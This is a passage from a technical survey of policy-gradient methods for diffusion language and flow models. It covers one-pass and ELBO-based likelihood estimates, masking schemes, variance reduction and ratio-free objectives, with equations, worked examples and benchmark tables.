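diffu-GRPO treats the tokens of an answer as independent of one another once the prompt is given, an assumption known as a mean-field approximation. Suppose a two-token answer should read either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal odds. A sampler that fills one position at a time writes "New" with probability 0.5 and then "York" with certainty, so the pair has probability 0.5. From two masks, the network gives "New" and "York" 0.5 each, and the product is 0.25. Half of the total probability goes to "New Angeles" and "Los York", which the model never writes when it fills one position at a time.

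Now suppose an update moves the odds of "New York" to 0.6:

| | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New" | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| "York" once "New" is visible | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "York" from two masks | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Pair, filled one at a time | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Pair, estimated in one pass | 0.25 | 0.36 | 1.44 |

diffu-GRPO clips the ratio of each token and never multiplies them, but the tokens are affected too. "York" has reached the usual limit of 1.2 although the model is no more likely than before to write it after "New". The error also grows with the number of tokens that depend on one another. If the first of ten tokens determined the other nine, the product of the one-pass ratios would be $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$, while the true ratio would still be 1.2.

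One-pass ratios can also miss a change completely. For example, an update could make the model follow "New" with "Angeles" half the time without changing its predictions when both tokens are masked. "New York" would then be half as probable, but both one-pass ratios would still be 1. The KL penalty wouldn't change either, because it uses the same estimates.

PPO's ratios for chat models are also approximate, but they give the correct gradient at the old policy. One-pass estimates don't, so even the first update goes in a somewhat wrong direction. For example, it makes "York" more probable when the whole answer is blank, rather than when "York" follows "New". Training probably works anyway because the same parameters produce both predictions, so raising one probability tends to raise the other.

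*DiFFPO* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared one-pass probabilities with those the model used during generation, for 100 prompts from each dataset. The two agree for the first token the sampler fills, when the answer is still blank. After that, the KL divergence between them grew steadily, as the sampler conditioned on more and more text that the one-pass estimate leaves out.

### Complementary masks

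Hiding only part of the answer gives the network some context, but it can then predict only the hidden tokens. *DiffuCoder* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a pair of masks. If the first hides 60% of the tokens, the second hides the other 40%. For "She sells old books", the network might predict "She" and "old" from "□ sells □ books", and "sells" and "books" from "She □ old □". The paper's method, coupled-GRPO, uses these predictions in GRPO's token ratios.

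Each token gets exactly one prediction from the pair. Two independent masks that each hide half the tokens would leave a quarter without a prediction and count another quarter twice. Gong and colleagues prove that coupling the masks reduces the variance of the estimates.

The estimates are still not exact. If both words of "New York" fall under the same mask, and the rest of the answer doesn't indicate the city, the error is the same as in diffu-GRPO. If they fall under different masks, the network predicts each word with the other visible. Both predictions are certain before and after the update, so the ratios are 1 and the model learns nothing about which city to choose.

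A third pass can help with this. In the diagram in *DiffuCoder*, coupled-GRPO also runs the network on a fully masked answer and averages the two predictions for each token, although *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it as using only the pair. For two tokens $a$ and $b$ under different masks, averaging the log-probabilities gives exactly the right total:

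$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log p(a) + \log p(b \mid a)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log p(b) + \log p(a \mid b)\big] = \log p(a,b)$$

Each bracket is the log-probability of the pair for one order of filling. In the example, the estimate is 0.5 before the update and 0.6 after it, so the ratio is 1.2. The identity requires the network's predictions to be consistent with one another, and it doesn't extend to longer answers in general.

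Gong and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model for code, which they had adapted from the autoregressive Qwen2.5-Coder. The reward came from automatic tests on 21,000 difficult programming problems. Rollouts used a high sampling temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely choices more common. In a diffusion model, this varies both the tokens and the order in which positions are filled. With this added variety, the model was more likely to solve a problem at least once in ten attempts.

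| Benchmark | Before | After coupled-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| MBPP | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| EvalPlus (stricter tests for both) | 63.6 | 67.9 |
| BigCodeBench, full | 35.7 | 40.4 |
| BigCodeBench, hard | 12.2 | 10.8 |

The trained model also lost less accuracy than the original when it generated code in half as many steps. These figures show the effect of the whole reinforcement learning stage, so we can't tell from them how much the paired masks contributed. *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* reports applying coupled-GRPO to the two puzzles, with scores of 34% to 48% on Countdown and 21% to 24% on Sudoku. Both ranges are higher than those for diffu-GRPO in *d1*, but different teams ran the experiments.

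### Spreading the masking rates over several updates

UniGRPO, the method in *MMaDA* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), varies the context using only one pass per update. It leaves the prompt complete and hides a random part of the answer. Only the hidden tokens contribute to that update, and the next update on the same answers hides a different share.

The first share is random, and the rest follow at equal intervals. For example, if a batch has five updates and starts at 100, the shares are 100, 300, 500, 700 and 900 on a scale from 0 (nothing hidden) to 1,000 (everything hidden). Over the batch, the network makes predictions from nearly complete, half-finished and nearly blank answers.

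The researchers compared masking schemes on GSM8K, starting from the same checkpoint. UniGRPO's scheme produced consistently higher rewards during training than diffu-GRPO's. When they drew the share of tokens masked at random for every update instead of spacing it evenly, the reward fluctuated more and took longer to level off. They report reward curves for these tests but not final accuracy, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

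MMaDA is an 8-billion-parameter model that generates both text and images by filling in masked tokens, so the same objective can train both abilities. It represents an image of 512 × 512 pixels with 1,024 tokens. For mathematics, the reward depends on whether the answer is correct and on its format. For images, the reward combines ImageReward, the model of human preferences also used in DPOK, with an automatic measure of how well the image matches the prompt.

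After training, MMaDA scored 73.4% on GSM8K and 36.0% on MATH, compared with 70.7% and 27.3% for LLaDA. Some of that gain came from supervised training on long worked solutions before UniGRPO. MMaDA's ImageReward score of 1.15 was the highest of the image generators compared, but only MMaDA had trained on that score in this way.

### One-pass probabilities as a second policy

*DiFFPO* interprets the one-pass estimates differently. They are exact for an imaginary model that fills every position at once from the prompt alone, though wrong for the model as it generates text. Zhao, Liang and colleagues call the imaginary model the surrogate policy. It shares its parameters with the real policy, and diffu-GRPO in effect trains the surrogate on answers generated by the real one.

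They prove that this carries over to the real policy if the two are close. For rewards between 0 and $M$, and a KL divergence from the surrogate to the real policy of at most $\varepsilon^2$ for all parameter values,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[R] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{surrogate}}[R] - \sqrt{2}\,M\varepsilon$$

With $M = 1$, the bound guarantees nothing once the divergence for a whole answer reaches 0.5 nats. In the two-city example, the divergence is infinite because the surrogate sometimes writes "New Angeles" and the real policy never does. The theorem is therefore mainly a reason to look for a better surrogate.

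DiFFPO makes two changes. The first adds a second pass, starting from a state that the sampler reached. Training picks a random step of the trajectory. It scores the tokens filled in up to that step from a blank answer, and all later tokens from the partly finished text at that step. If the step falls between "New" and "York", both probabilities are exact. Zhao, Liang and colleagues prove that this is a better approximation on average than a single pass, provided that the model always predicts the remaining tokens better from later states than from earlier ones. The method resembles TraceRL's merging of steps, with two groups and a random boundary.

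The second change corrects for the fact that the surrogate did not write the answers. It multiplies each token's term by

$$\min\left(C,\; \frac{p_{\text{old}}^{\text{surrogate}}(x^\ell)}{p_{\text{old}}^{\text{real}}(x^\ell)}\right)$$

where $C$ is a cap that prevents extreme weights. If the surrogate gives "York" a probability of 0.5 and the real policy gave it 1, the token counts half. Tokens that depended heavily on context missing from the estimate therefore have less influence on the update.

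Zhao, Liang and colleagues compared these versions on LLaDA, with answers of up to 256 tokens:

| Training | Countdown | Sudoku | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 | 7.4 | 75.9 | 34.2 |
| diffu-GRPO | 34.4 | 24.5 | 79.2 | 35.6 |
| With the second pass | 44.5 | 29.7 | 81.1 | 35.8 |
| With the second pass and the correction | 48.8 | 43.2 | 83.5 | 36.4 |

Both changes helped on every task, and they helped most on the puzzles. Each score is the best from five random seeds and several checkpoints, so the small differences on MATH500 may be due to chance.

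DiFFPO can also train the sampler. The sampler in these experiments fills as many positions as it can while the sum of their entropies stays below a threshold, and a small added layer chooses the threshold for each prompt. Random noise in this choice gives each threshold a probability, so training can treat the threshold as one more token with its own clipped ratio. On Sudoku, this raised accuracy from 32.2% to 37.2% and reduced the average number of network runs per answer from 141 to 57. On GSM8K, accuracy stayed almost the same (83.5% and 84.0%), while the average number of runs fell from 58 to 44.

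### Biased estimates and noisy ones

One objection to all these methods is that their token probabilities, unlike those of an autoregressive model, do not multiply to the output likelihood, so the ratios do not form a valid importance weight. The product of one-pass probabilities is the output's probability under a different policy. With partial masks, the product may not be a probability under any policy. In the example, two complementary masks that separate the words give "New York" and "Los Angeles" a probability of 1 each, so the total exceeds 1.

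Yang, Tian and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities in a diffusion model don't combine to give a sequence likelihood, but they still use them for the ratios. Other researchers have concluded that the whole answer should be treated as a single action, with one ratio based on its estimated likelihood.

diffu-GRPO's biased estimate may still train better than an accurate but noisy one. For a given prompt mask, it depends only on the model's parameters, so the ratio changes only when the model does. With random answer masks, the gradient varies with which tokens are hidden, even if both policies share the mask. LLaDA's evaluation uses a Monte Carlo estimate that averages over 128 random masks to reduce this noise, but that would be far too slow for training.

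The masking experiments give this argument some indirect support. Masking much of the prompt destabilised diffu-GRPO, and choosing the masked share fully at random made UniGRPO's reward fluctuate. But a little random masking of the prompt helped, and UniGRPO's varied masks led to higher rewards than diffu-GRPO's approach of always masking the whole answer. DiFFPO's second pass also adds a random choice, and it improved all four scores. These gains suggest that the bias of a single pass harms results, even though steady estimates are useful.

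*DACA-GRPO* (Karimi Monsefi, Culver and colleagues, 2026) splits the answer's tokens into four groups and hides one group at a time, so the network predicts each token with three quarters of the answer visible. It averages the resulting log-probability with the one computed with the whole answer hidden, and uses the average in diffu-GRPO's ratio. For answers of 512 tokens, this raised accuracy from 35.4% to 40.6% on HumanEval, from 44.2% to 48.6% on MBPP and from 79.8% to 81.5% on GSM8K.

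They left this change out for Sudoku and Countdown because it makes the model collapse on short, tightly constrained answers. A puzzle has only about seven empty cells, so the visible ones nearly determine the rest. The model gets better at filling the last gaps, like predicting "New" when "York" is already visible, but not at starting from a blank answer.

Kim, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reinforcement for Visual-Textual Thinking with Discrete Diffusion Model*, describe a similar leak in a model that edits an image and then writes about it. A random mask over both can hide part of the image while leaving the later text visible, which never happens during generation. They therefore score the image tokens without the text.

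Sudoku and Countdown are also the tasks on which DiFFPO's extra context helped most. The results probably differ because DiFFPO takes its context from a state the sampler reached, whereas *DACA-GRPO* reveals most of a finished answer. This explanation relies on comparing papers, which report widely different results for the same algorithm. On Countdown with 256-token answers, diffu-GRPO scored 31.3% in *d1*, 34.4% in *DiFFPO* and 50.3% in *DACA-GRPO*, with all three starting from the same model.

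## Using the ELBO in place of the output likelihood

Token probabilities from one or two passes don't multiply to the likelihood of an answer. Several methods avoid this problem by treating the whole answer as a single action, so that PPO needs only one probability ratio per answer. They estimate that ratio from the evidence lower bound (ELBO) under the current and the old policy:

$$\hat r(\theta) = \exp\Big(\widehat{\mathrm{ELBO}}_\theta(x) - \widehat{\mathrm{ELBO}}_{\text{old}}(x)\Big)$$

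The hats mark estimates. Training hides random tokens in the finished answer, runs both policies on the partly hidden answer, and compares how well they predict the hidden tokens. This comparison doesn't need the denoising trajectory, so the rollouts can come from any sampler.

### Errors in the ratio

The log-likelihood is the ELBO plus a gap that is never negative. The true log-ratio is therefore

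$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)} = \big(\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x) - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{old}}(x)\big) + \big(\text{gap}_\theta(x) - \text{gap}_{\text{old}}(x)\big)$$

If an update leaves the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood unchanged, the gap cancels in the ratio, even when the bound is loose. If the update changes the gap, the estimated ratio is wrong. Suppose a model can fill in a two-token answer in two equally likely orders, and each order produces the answer with probability 0.02. An update changes these probabilities to 0.05 and 0.001. The likelihood is their average, which rises from 0.02 to 0.0255, so the true ratio is 1.28. The ELBO is the average of their logarithms, which falls from −3.91 to −4.95, so the estimated ratio is 0.35.

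Using the ELBO in place of the likelihood is most harmful for bad answers. An objective that lowers the ELBO of a bad answer can favour an update that makes the model write that answer more often, because lowering a lower bound doesn't force the likelihood down. Raising the ELBO of a good answer is safer because the likelihood can never be below it, but a small rise can still come from a smaller gap between the two rather than a higher likelihood.

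Random masks cause a different error. Suppose the policy hasn't changed, so the true ratio is 1, but the masks add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the log-ratio. Clipping would then drop the 36% of good answers whose estimated ratios are above 1.2 and the 33% of bad answers whose estimated ratios are below 0.8, and the remaining answers would get random weights.

The average ratio would also be about 1.13 instead of 1, because the exponential function enlarges overestimates more than it shrinks underestimates. A bigger batch reduces the randomness but not this bias. With a standard deviation of 0.1, only 5% of the ratios would be outside the interval, and the average would be 1.005.

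### Reducing the noise

*LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this noise in direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of PPO. DPO's loss needs four ELBOs, for the chosen and the rejected answer under both the policy and the reference model. The loss combines them into a preference score and applies a curved function to that score, so noise in the score again biases the loss estimate. Zhu and colleagues prove that reducing the variance of the score lowers the upper bounds on the bias and variance of the loss estimate.

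Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), has three parts:

- It uses more masks per answer, eight by default.
- It draws a new masking rate for every mask instead of several masks at the same rate.
- It uses the same masks for the policy and the reference model.

The researchers tested each part on LLaDA's 8-billion-parameter instruction model:

| Masks per answer | Variance of the score | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
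|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 4, all at one rate | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4, at different rates | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 4, at different rates, not shared | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |
| 8, at different rates | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |

Using the same masks for both models reduces the variance of the difference between their ELBO estimates about a thousandfold, with no extra computation. A masked text that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so most of the error cancels. PPO would use the same masks for the current and old policies, so every ratio would be exactly 1 before the first update.

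Without shared masks, the noise in the preference score had a standard deviation of 47, which is large given that a score of 5 already means a preference of more than 99%. Benchmark results changed much less than this noise would suggest, and the result on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, even improved. Zhu and colleagues suspect that separate masks expose the model to more varied data. DPO may also tolerate noise better than PPO would, because its sigmoid function keeps the weight of each pair between 0 and 1, while PPO's probability ratio has no upper limit.

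The resulting model, LLaDA 1.5, was trained on 350,000 preference pairs. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 78.6% to 83.3%, and its score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, rose from 62.2 to 66.2. Training with eight masks took about eight times as much computation as training with one, but still less than 0.5% of the computation used for pretraining. Training with a single mask had already raised GSM8K accuracy to 80.1%, so noise reduction accounts for only part of the improvement.

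*Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* splits the noise in a single ELBO estimate into the part that comes from the masking rate and the part that comes from the choice of tokens to hide at that rate. In measurements on 1,000 web texts, most of the variance came from the rate. This makes sense because predicting a few missing words is much easier than predicting nearly all of them. The average loss rises smoothly with the rate, and the ELBO is minus the area under that curve.

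The paper's method, group diffusion policy optimisation (GDPO), therefore uses fixed masking rates chosen by Gaussian quadrature, a standard way to estimate the area under a curve from a few points. Suppose the loss at rate $t$ is $20 + 60t^2$, an invented curve with an area of 40 under it between $t = 0$ and $t = 1$. A single random rate could give any value from 20 to 80. Two-point quadrature uses rates of about 0.211 and 0.789, where the losses are about 22.7 and 57.3, and their average is exactly 40. Real loss curves aren't this simple, and the tokens to mask at each rate are still chosen at random.

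The researchers compared the estimates with a reference based on 1,024 samples and found that two or three points gave most of the benefit. They also trained four models on Countdown, varying only the ELBO estimator. Three fixed masking rates led to clearly higher accuracy than random rates, even when the random version used more masks.

GDPO puts the ELBO ratio into GRPO's clipped objective, without dividing the advantages by the spread of rewards. The table gives the best accuracy across three answer lengths, with supervised fine-tuning before both methods:

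| Task | diffu-GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 42.2 | 80.9 |
| Sudoku | 22.1 | 27.7 |
| GSM8K | 82.1 | 85.0 |
| MATH500 | 40.2 | 41.4 |

The diffu-GRPO scores match those in *d1*, so the two methods probably didn't run under identical conditions. *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* reports that, without supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on the programming benchmark MBPP rose from 41.2% to 50.6% for 256-token answers. On HumanEval, accuracy for the shortest answers fell from 27.4% to 26.2%.

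### More masks in the same memory

Memory also limits the number of masks. The ratio is the exponential of an average over masks, so the gradient for one mask depends on the results for all the others. A straightforward implementation therefore keeps the intermediate results of every forward pass until the last one is finished. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could fit only four masks per answer in memory for mathematics and puzzles, and two for programming, on NVIDIA H800 GPUs (*Boundary-Guided Policy Optimization for Memory-efficient RL of Diffusion Large Language Models*).

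Their method, boundary-guided policy optimisation (BGPO), replaces the exponential with a sum that has a separate term for each mask. If $d_j$ is the difference between the two policies' estimates for mask $j$, and $n$ is the number of masks, then

$$A\,e^{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j d_j} \;\ge\; \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_j A\,(1+d_j) & \text{if } A \ge 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_j A\,e^{d_j} & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

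With two masks and differences of 0.3 and −0.1, the exponential of their average is 1.105. The sum gives 1.100 instead of 1.105 for an advantage of +1, and −1.127 instead of −1.105 for an advantage of −1. With the sum, training can process one mask, add its gradient to the total and free the memory before starting the next.

Before the first update on a batch, all the differences are zero, so the sum has the same value and gradient as the original. After that, it is an approximation. An implementation could keep the exact exponential by running the model twice on each mask, first to find the average and then to compute the gradients, but this would take more computation.

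BGPO used 32 masks for Sudoku and 16 for the other tasks. Lin and colleagues compared it with diffu-GRPO and with an online version of VRPO, which uses the ordinary ELBO ratio with as many masks as fitted into memory:

| Task | Before | diffu-GRPO | ELBO ratio, 2 or 4 masks | BGPO, 16 or 32 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 39.6 | 43.1 | 44.1 | 45.7 |
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 82.1 | 83.3 | 84.3 |
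| HumanEval | 45.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 47.6 |
| MBPP | 39.1 | 40.3 | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| Sudoku | 12.0 | 26.7 | 26.1 | 26.9 |
| Countdown | 19.5 | 53.1 | 84.8 | 87.5 |

The extra masks improved every score, but by less than three points. On Countdown, replacing the one-pass estimate with the ELBO made a much bigger difference than adding masks. On Sudoku, neither change mattered much.

The BGPO scores in the table come from training with one update per batch. Every ratio is then 1, so the extra masks can only have helped by making the gradient less noisy. With two updates per batch, BGPO scored slightly lower on five of the six tasks. Lin and colleagues took each score from the best checkpoint of the run.

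### Long answers

The difference between two ELBOs tends to grow with the length of the answer. If an update raises each token's contribution by 0.01, the ratio for an answer of 256 tokens is 12.9. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* found this raw ratio unusable in practice. Its method, ELBO-based sequence-level policy optimisation (ESPO), divides the log-ratio by the number of tokens $L$, as GSPO does for chat models:

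$$\hat r(\theta) = \exp\left(\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{ELBO}}_\theta(x) - \widehat{\mathrm{ELBO}}_{\text{old}}(x)}{L}\right)$$

The ratio in the example becomes 1.01. Dividing by length also reduces the noise. For a 256-token answer, a standard deviation of 0.5 in the log-ratio becomes 0.002, far too small to push a ratio outside the usual clipping interval. But the true change shrinks by the same factor, so the relative error stays the same. As with GSPO, the clipping interval must then be much narrower.

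GDPO's published formula doesn't divide the log-ratio by length, yet its training worked. Its less noisy estimates or smaller updates might explain this.

ESPO also changes the KL penalty. GRPO's formula contains an exponential, which is harmless for a single token but can become very large for a whole answer. If an answer's ELBO is 10 lower under the policy than under the reference model, GRPO's formula gives a penalty of about 22,000. ESPO uses half the squared difference, which gives 50.

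In a test on Sudoku, training made little progress with GRPO's formula, was stable with the squared difference, and collapsed with the unsquared difference. The collapse isn't surprising if the difference is part of the objective, because the gradient of the log-likelihood averages to zero over the model's own answers. The unsquared difference therefore adds noise without pulling the policy back towards the reference model.

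Another Sudoku experiment varied the action and the probability estimate separately:

| | One-pass estimate | ELBO |
|---|---|---|
| One ratio per token | barely learned | learned at first, then collapsed |
| One ratio per answer | barely learned | stable, with the highest reward |

The collapse with one ELBO ratio per token supports the argument for treating the answer as one action. The ELBO is a bound only for the whole answer, and an individual token's share of it isn't a probability. But this evidence comes from one task, and coupled-GRPO and UniGRPO have both improved models with ratios for individual tokens.

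The main results of *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* cover two models. The scores are averages over three answer lengths:

| Task | LLaDA | with diffu-GRPO | with ESPO | Dream | with diffu-GRPO | with ESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 78.0 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| MATH | 37.0 | 37.7 | 39.5 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Countdown | 18.7 | 33.9 | 81.0 | 11.2 | 30.8 | 66.8 |
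| Sudoku | 15.7 | 22.2 | 86.0 | 8.5 | 61.7 | 71.8 |

ESPO's lead is large on most puzzle comparisons but only 0.9 to 4 points on mathematics. The one-pass estimate worked much better on Sudoku for Dream than for LLaDA, so its failure in the earlier test may not apply to other models.

### An upper bound for bad answers

Less noise doesn't solve the problem that lowering the ELBO of a bad answer may leave its likelihood unchanged. Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025), in *SPG*, address this with a second bound. Their sandwiched policy gradient (SPG) raises the ELBO of answers with positive advantages, and lowers an upper bound on the log-likelihood of answers with negative advantages. It multiplies the advantage by the bound and uses no probability ratio, so it is closer to REINFORCE than to PPO. Apart from a constant, the upper bound is

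$$\frac{1}{b} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log\, \mathbb{E}_{t,\,z_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\;\mathbf{1}[z_t^\ell = \text{mask}]\;\; p_\theta(x^\ell \mid z_t)^b\right]$$

where $b \ge 1$ is a setting that controls how tight the bound is, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the token is hidden and 0 otherwise.

The logarithm is outside the average here, so the masked texts in which the network gives a token a high probability have the most influence. The earlier example with two orders shows why this helps. When their probabilities are 0.05 and 0.001, the first order accounts for 98% of the likelihood and gets 98% of the weight in the gradient of the log-likelihood. The gradient of the ELBO weights both orders equally, so lowering the ELBO puts half the weight on an order that hardly ever produces the answer.

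The upper bound gives only a weak guarantee, because its constant can put it far above the true log-likelihood. The constant grows without limit as the denoising steps become finer, since the probability of any exact sequence of masks approaches zero, but it doesn't affect the gradient. Estimating the bound from a few masks also introduces bias, because the estimate takes the logarithm of a noisy average.

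For these reasons, Wang and colleagues use a weighted mixture of the upper bound and the ELBO for bad answers. They prove that the best mixture has a less noisy gradient than either bound alone. They report that accuracy improved over the best earlier methods by 27.0% on Sudoku and 18.4% on Countdown, but by only 3.6% on GSM8K and 2.6% on MATH500. These figures are for the complete method, which also changes how training masks the answers.

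### When the gap grows during training

Pretraining raises the ELBO on real text, which tends to keep the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood small. In *DiPOD*, Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning can widen this gap again, because an update can lower the ELBO of a bad answer by increasing the gap instead of reducing the likelihood. As the gap changes, the gradient of the ELBO departs from that of the log-likelihood, and updates no longer reliably raise the reward. Jiang and colleagues call this "double drift" and believe it also affects SPG, because a valid bound on the objective doesn't guarantee that each gradient step goes in the right direction.

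Their remedy is to add a term that raises the ELBO of every rollout, whatever its reward. For rollouts from the current policy, the gradient of the log-likelihood averages to zero, which leaves only the gap:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \text{gap}_\theta(x)\big]$$

On average, the extra term therefore reduces the gap without otherwise changing which answers the model gives. This holds only approximately after several updates on the same batch, or with a confidence-based sampler, which the standard ELBO doesn't describe.

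In the simplest case, the extra term has the same effect as adding a constant to every advantage. With a coefficient of 0.2, advantages of +1 and −1 become 1.2 and −0.8. If training used exact likelihoods, this would make no difference on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't.

Jiang and colleagues report more stable training and higher rewards than earlier methods on mathematics and puzzles. In their GSM8K experiment with a plain ELBO objective, the reward rose at first, then became unstable. A growing gap between the ELBO and the likelihood could explain this, but the constant also gives less weight to bad answers. Tian and colleagues traced the collapse of chat models trained on old rollouts to answers with negative advantages, so DiPOD may work partly by weakening those updates.

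### Blocks and pruned answers

To match the way LLaDA generates text in blocks, SPG chooses one block at random, masks tokens inside it, and masks the later blocks completely. It also masks 15% of the tokens in the prompt and the earlier blocks, following the use of prompt masks in diffu-GRPO.

*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses ELBO-based block-level policy optimisation (EBPO). In a block diffusion model, each block can have its own bound that uses the correct context from earlier blocks, and the remaining gap comes only from the different orders in which a block's tokens can be filled in. LLaDA2.1 can also edit tokens it has already written. The standard ELBO for masked diffusion doesn't describe such edits, because it assumes that visible tokens never change.

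Liu and colleagues, who identified noisy ELBO estimates as a cause of unstable updates, propose another way to reduce the noise, called spatio-temporal pruning (STP), which leaves fewer tokens to chance. STP copies a random 5% of an answer's tokens from an answer the model generated earlier, and skips the last 5% of the denoising process by filling in all the remaining tokens at once. The copied tokens never include the final result, so the model can't be rewarded for copying a solution.

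The ELBO then covers fewer uncertain tokens, and Liu and colleagues prove that this lowers the variance of its estimate. Training took 13.1% less time than with diffu-GRPO. On logic tasks, accuracy was up to 81.7% higher in relative terms than with GRPO and ordinary ELBO estimates. Fixing one token in twenty probably removes only a little noise, so the copied tokens may have helped mainly by leading the model to try different solutions.

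### Robot actions and images

For continuous outputs, the training loss can play the same role as the ELBO. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) introduced flow policy optimisation (FPO), which trains flow models to choose actions, such as a robot's movements. To score a finished action $x_0$, FPO mixes it with random noise $x_1$ at a random time $t$ and measures the error in the predicted velocity:

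$$\hat r(\theta) = \exp\big(\hat\ell_{\text{old}} - \hat\ell_\theta\big), \qquad \ell_\theta = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_1}\Big[\big\|v_\theta(x_t, t) - (x_1 - x_0)\big\|^2\Big]$$

If the loss for an action falls from 0.50 to 0.40, the ratio is 1.105. This ratio goes into PPO's clipped objective without further changes. The advantage can come from a value network or from a group average.

*ReFPO* (2026) explains why this works. With suitable weights for the different noise levels, the loss equals minus the ELBO plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model's parameters and so cancels in the ratio. The noise problem is the same as for text. According to *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), FPO uses the same times and noise samples for both policies, just as VRPO uses the same masks for both.

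Robot policies trained with PPO usually draw each action from a single bell curve. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, that curve may be centred on the obstacle. A flow model can learn both routes. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) presents FPO++, an updated version that works on real robots. Jiang and colleagues tested their extra ELBO term on motion tracking for humanoid robots. PolicyFlow, described in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), instead estimates the likelihood ratio itself. It uses random samples to estimate how much the flow spreads out or concentrates probability along its path.

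*Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an ELBO-based estimate can compete with the exact step probabilities of DDPO and Flow-GRPO for image generation. The experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and varied the objective, the likelihood estimate and the sampler separately. The likelihood estimate mattered most. With several objectives, ELBO-based estimates led to faster learning and better final scores than step probabilities did. Removing clipping had a negligible effect on the final scores.

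Unlike step probabilities, the ELBO requires only the finished image, so training can use the same deterministic sampler as the deployed model, with as few as 10 steps. This avoids the mismatch that Sheng and colleagues measured between noisy sampling in training and deterministic sampling in use.

The ELBO also lets developers choose how much each noise level counts. The true bound uses the weight $(1-t)/t$, the same factor that makes Flow-GRPO's ratios much more sensitive at late steps. Choi and colleagues tested this weight, an equal weight for all noise levels, and a weight that adapts to the size of the error. The last two don't give a strict bound on the image's likelihood, so calling the result an ELBO is somewhat loose.

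Their best method raised the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.95 in 90 GPU-hours. They report that it was 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO and twice as efficient as DiffusionNFT. The starting score was lower than the 0.63 in the Flow-GRPO experiments, probably because they generated images without classifier-free guidance. Omitting guidance halves the network runs per image, so part of the speed advantage over Flow-GRPO may come from that rather than from the ELBO.

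## Objectives that do without the probability ratio

PPO computes the probability ratio between the current and the old policy by exponentiating an estimated log-ratio, which magnifies large errors. If the estimate is too high by 0.5, a ratio that should be 1 becomes 1.65. Several methods for diffusion models therefore leave out this ratio.

PPO uses the probability ratio to correct for rollouts from an earlier policy and to limit how far the policy moves. Objectives without the ratio have to handle both problems another way. Plain policy gradients on fresh rollouts don't need the correction, but they still need a limit on how far the policy moves, and chat models trained without an effective ratio have sometimes collapsed. Most of the methods below instead work out where a penalised update should end and train the model towards that point.

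### From a penalised update to weighted training

Tang, Dolga and colleagues (2025), in *wd1*, start from an update that raises the average advantage but charges for distance from the old policy:

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[A(x)] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{old}})$$

This is the RLHF objective with the old policy in place of the reference model, so its optimum has the same form:

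$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{old}}(x)\,e^{A(x)/\lambda}$$

The full method, wd1, also has a penalty for distance from the reference model, but the experiments set it to zero.

The next step is to train the current policy to imitate $p^*$ by minimising $D_{\text{KL}}(p^*\|p_\theta)$. The only part of this divergence that depends on $\theta$ is the average of $-\log p_\theta(x)$ over outputs from $p^*$. Nobody can sample from $p^*$ directly, but importance weighting allows training to use outputs from the old policy:

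$$-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\log p_\theta(x)\right] = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{e^{A(x)/\lambda}}{Z}\,\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

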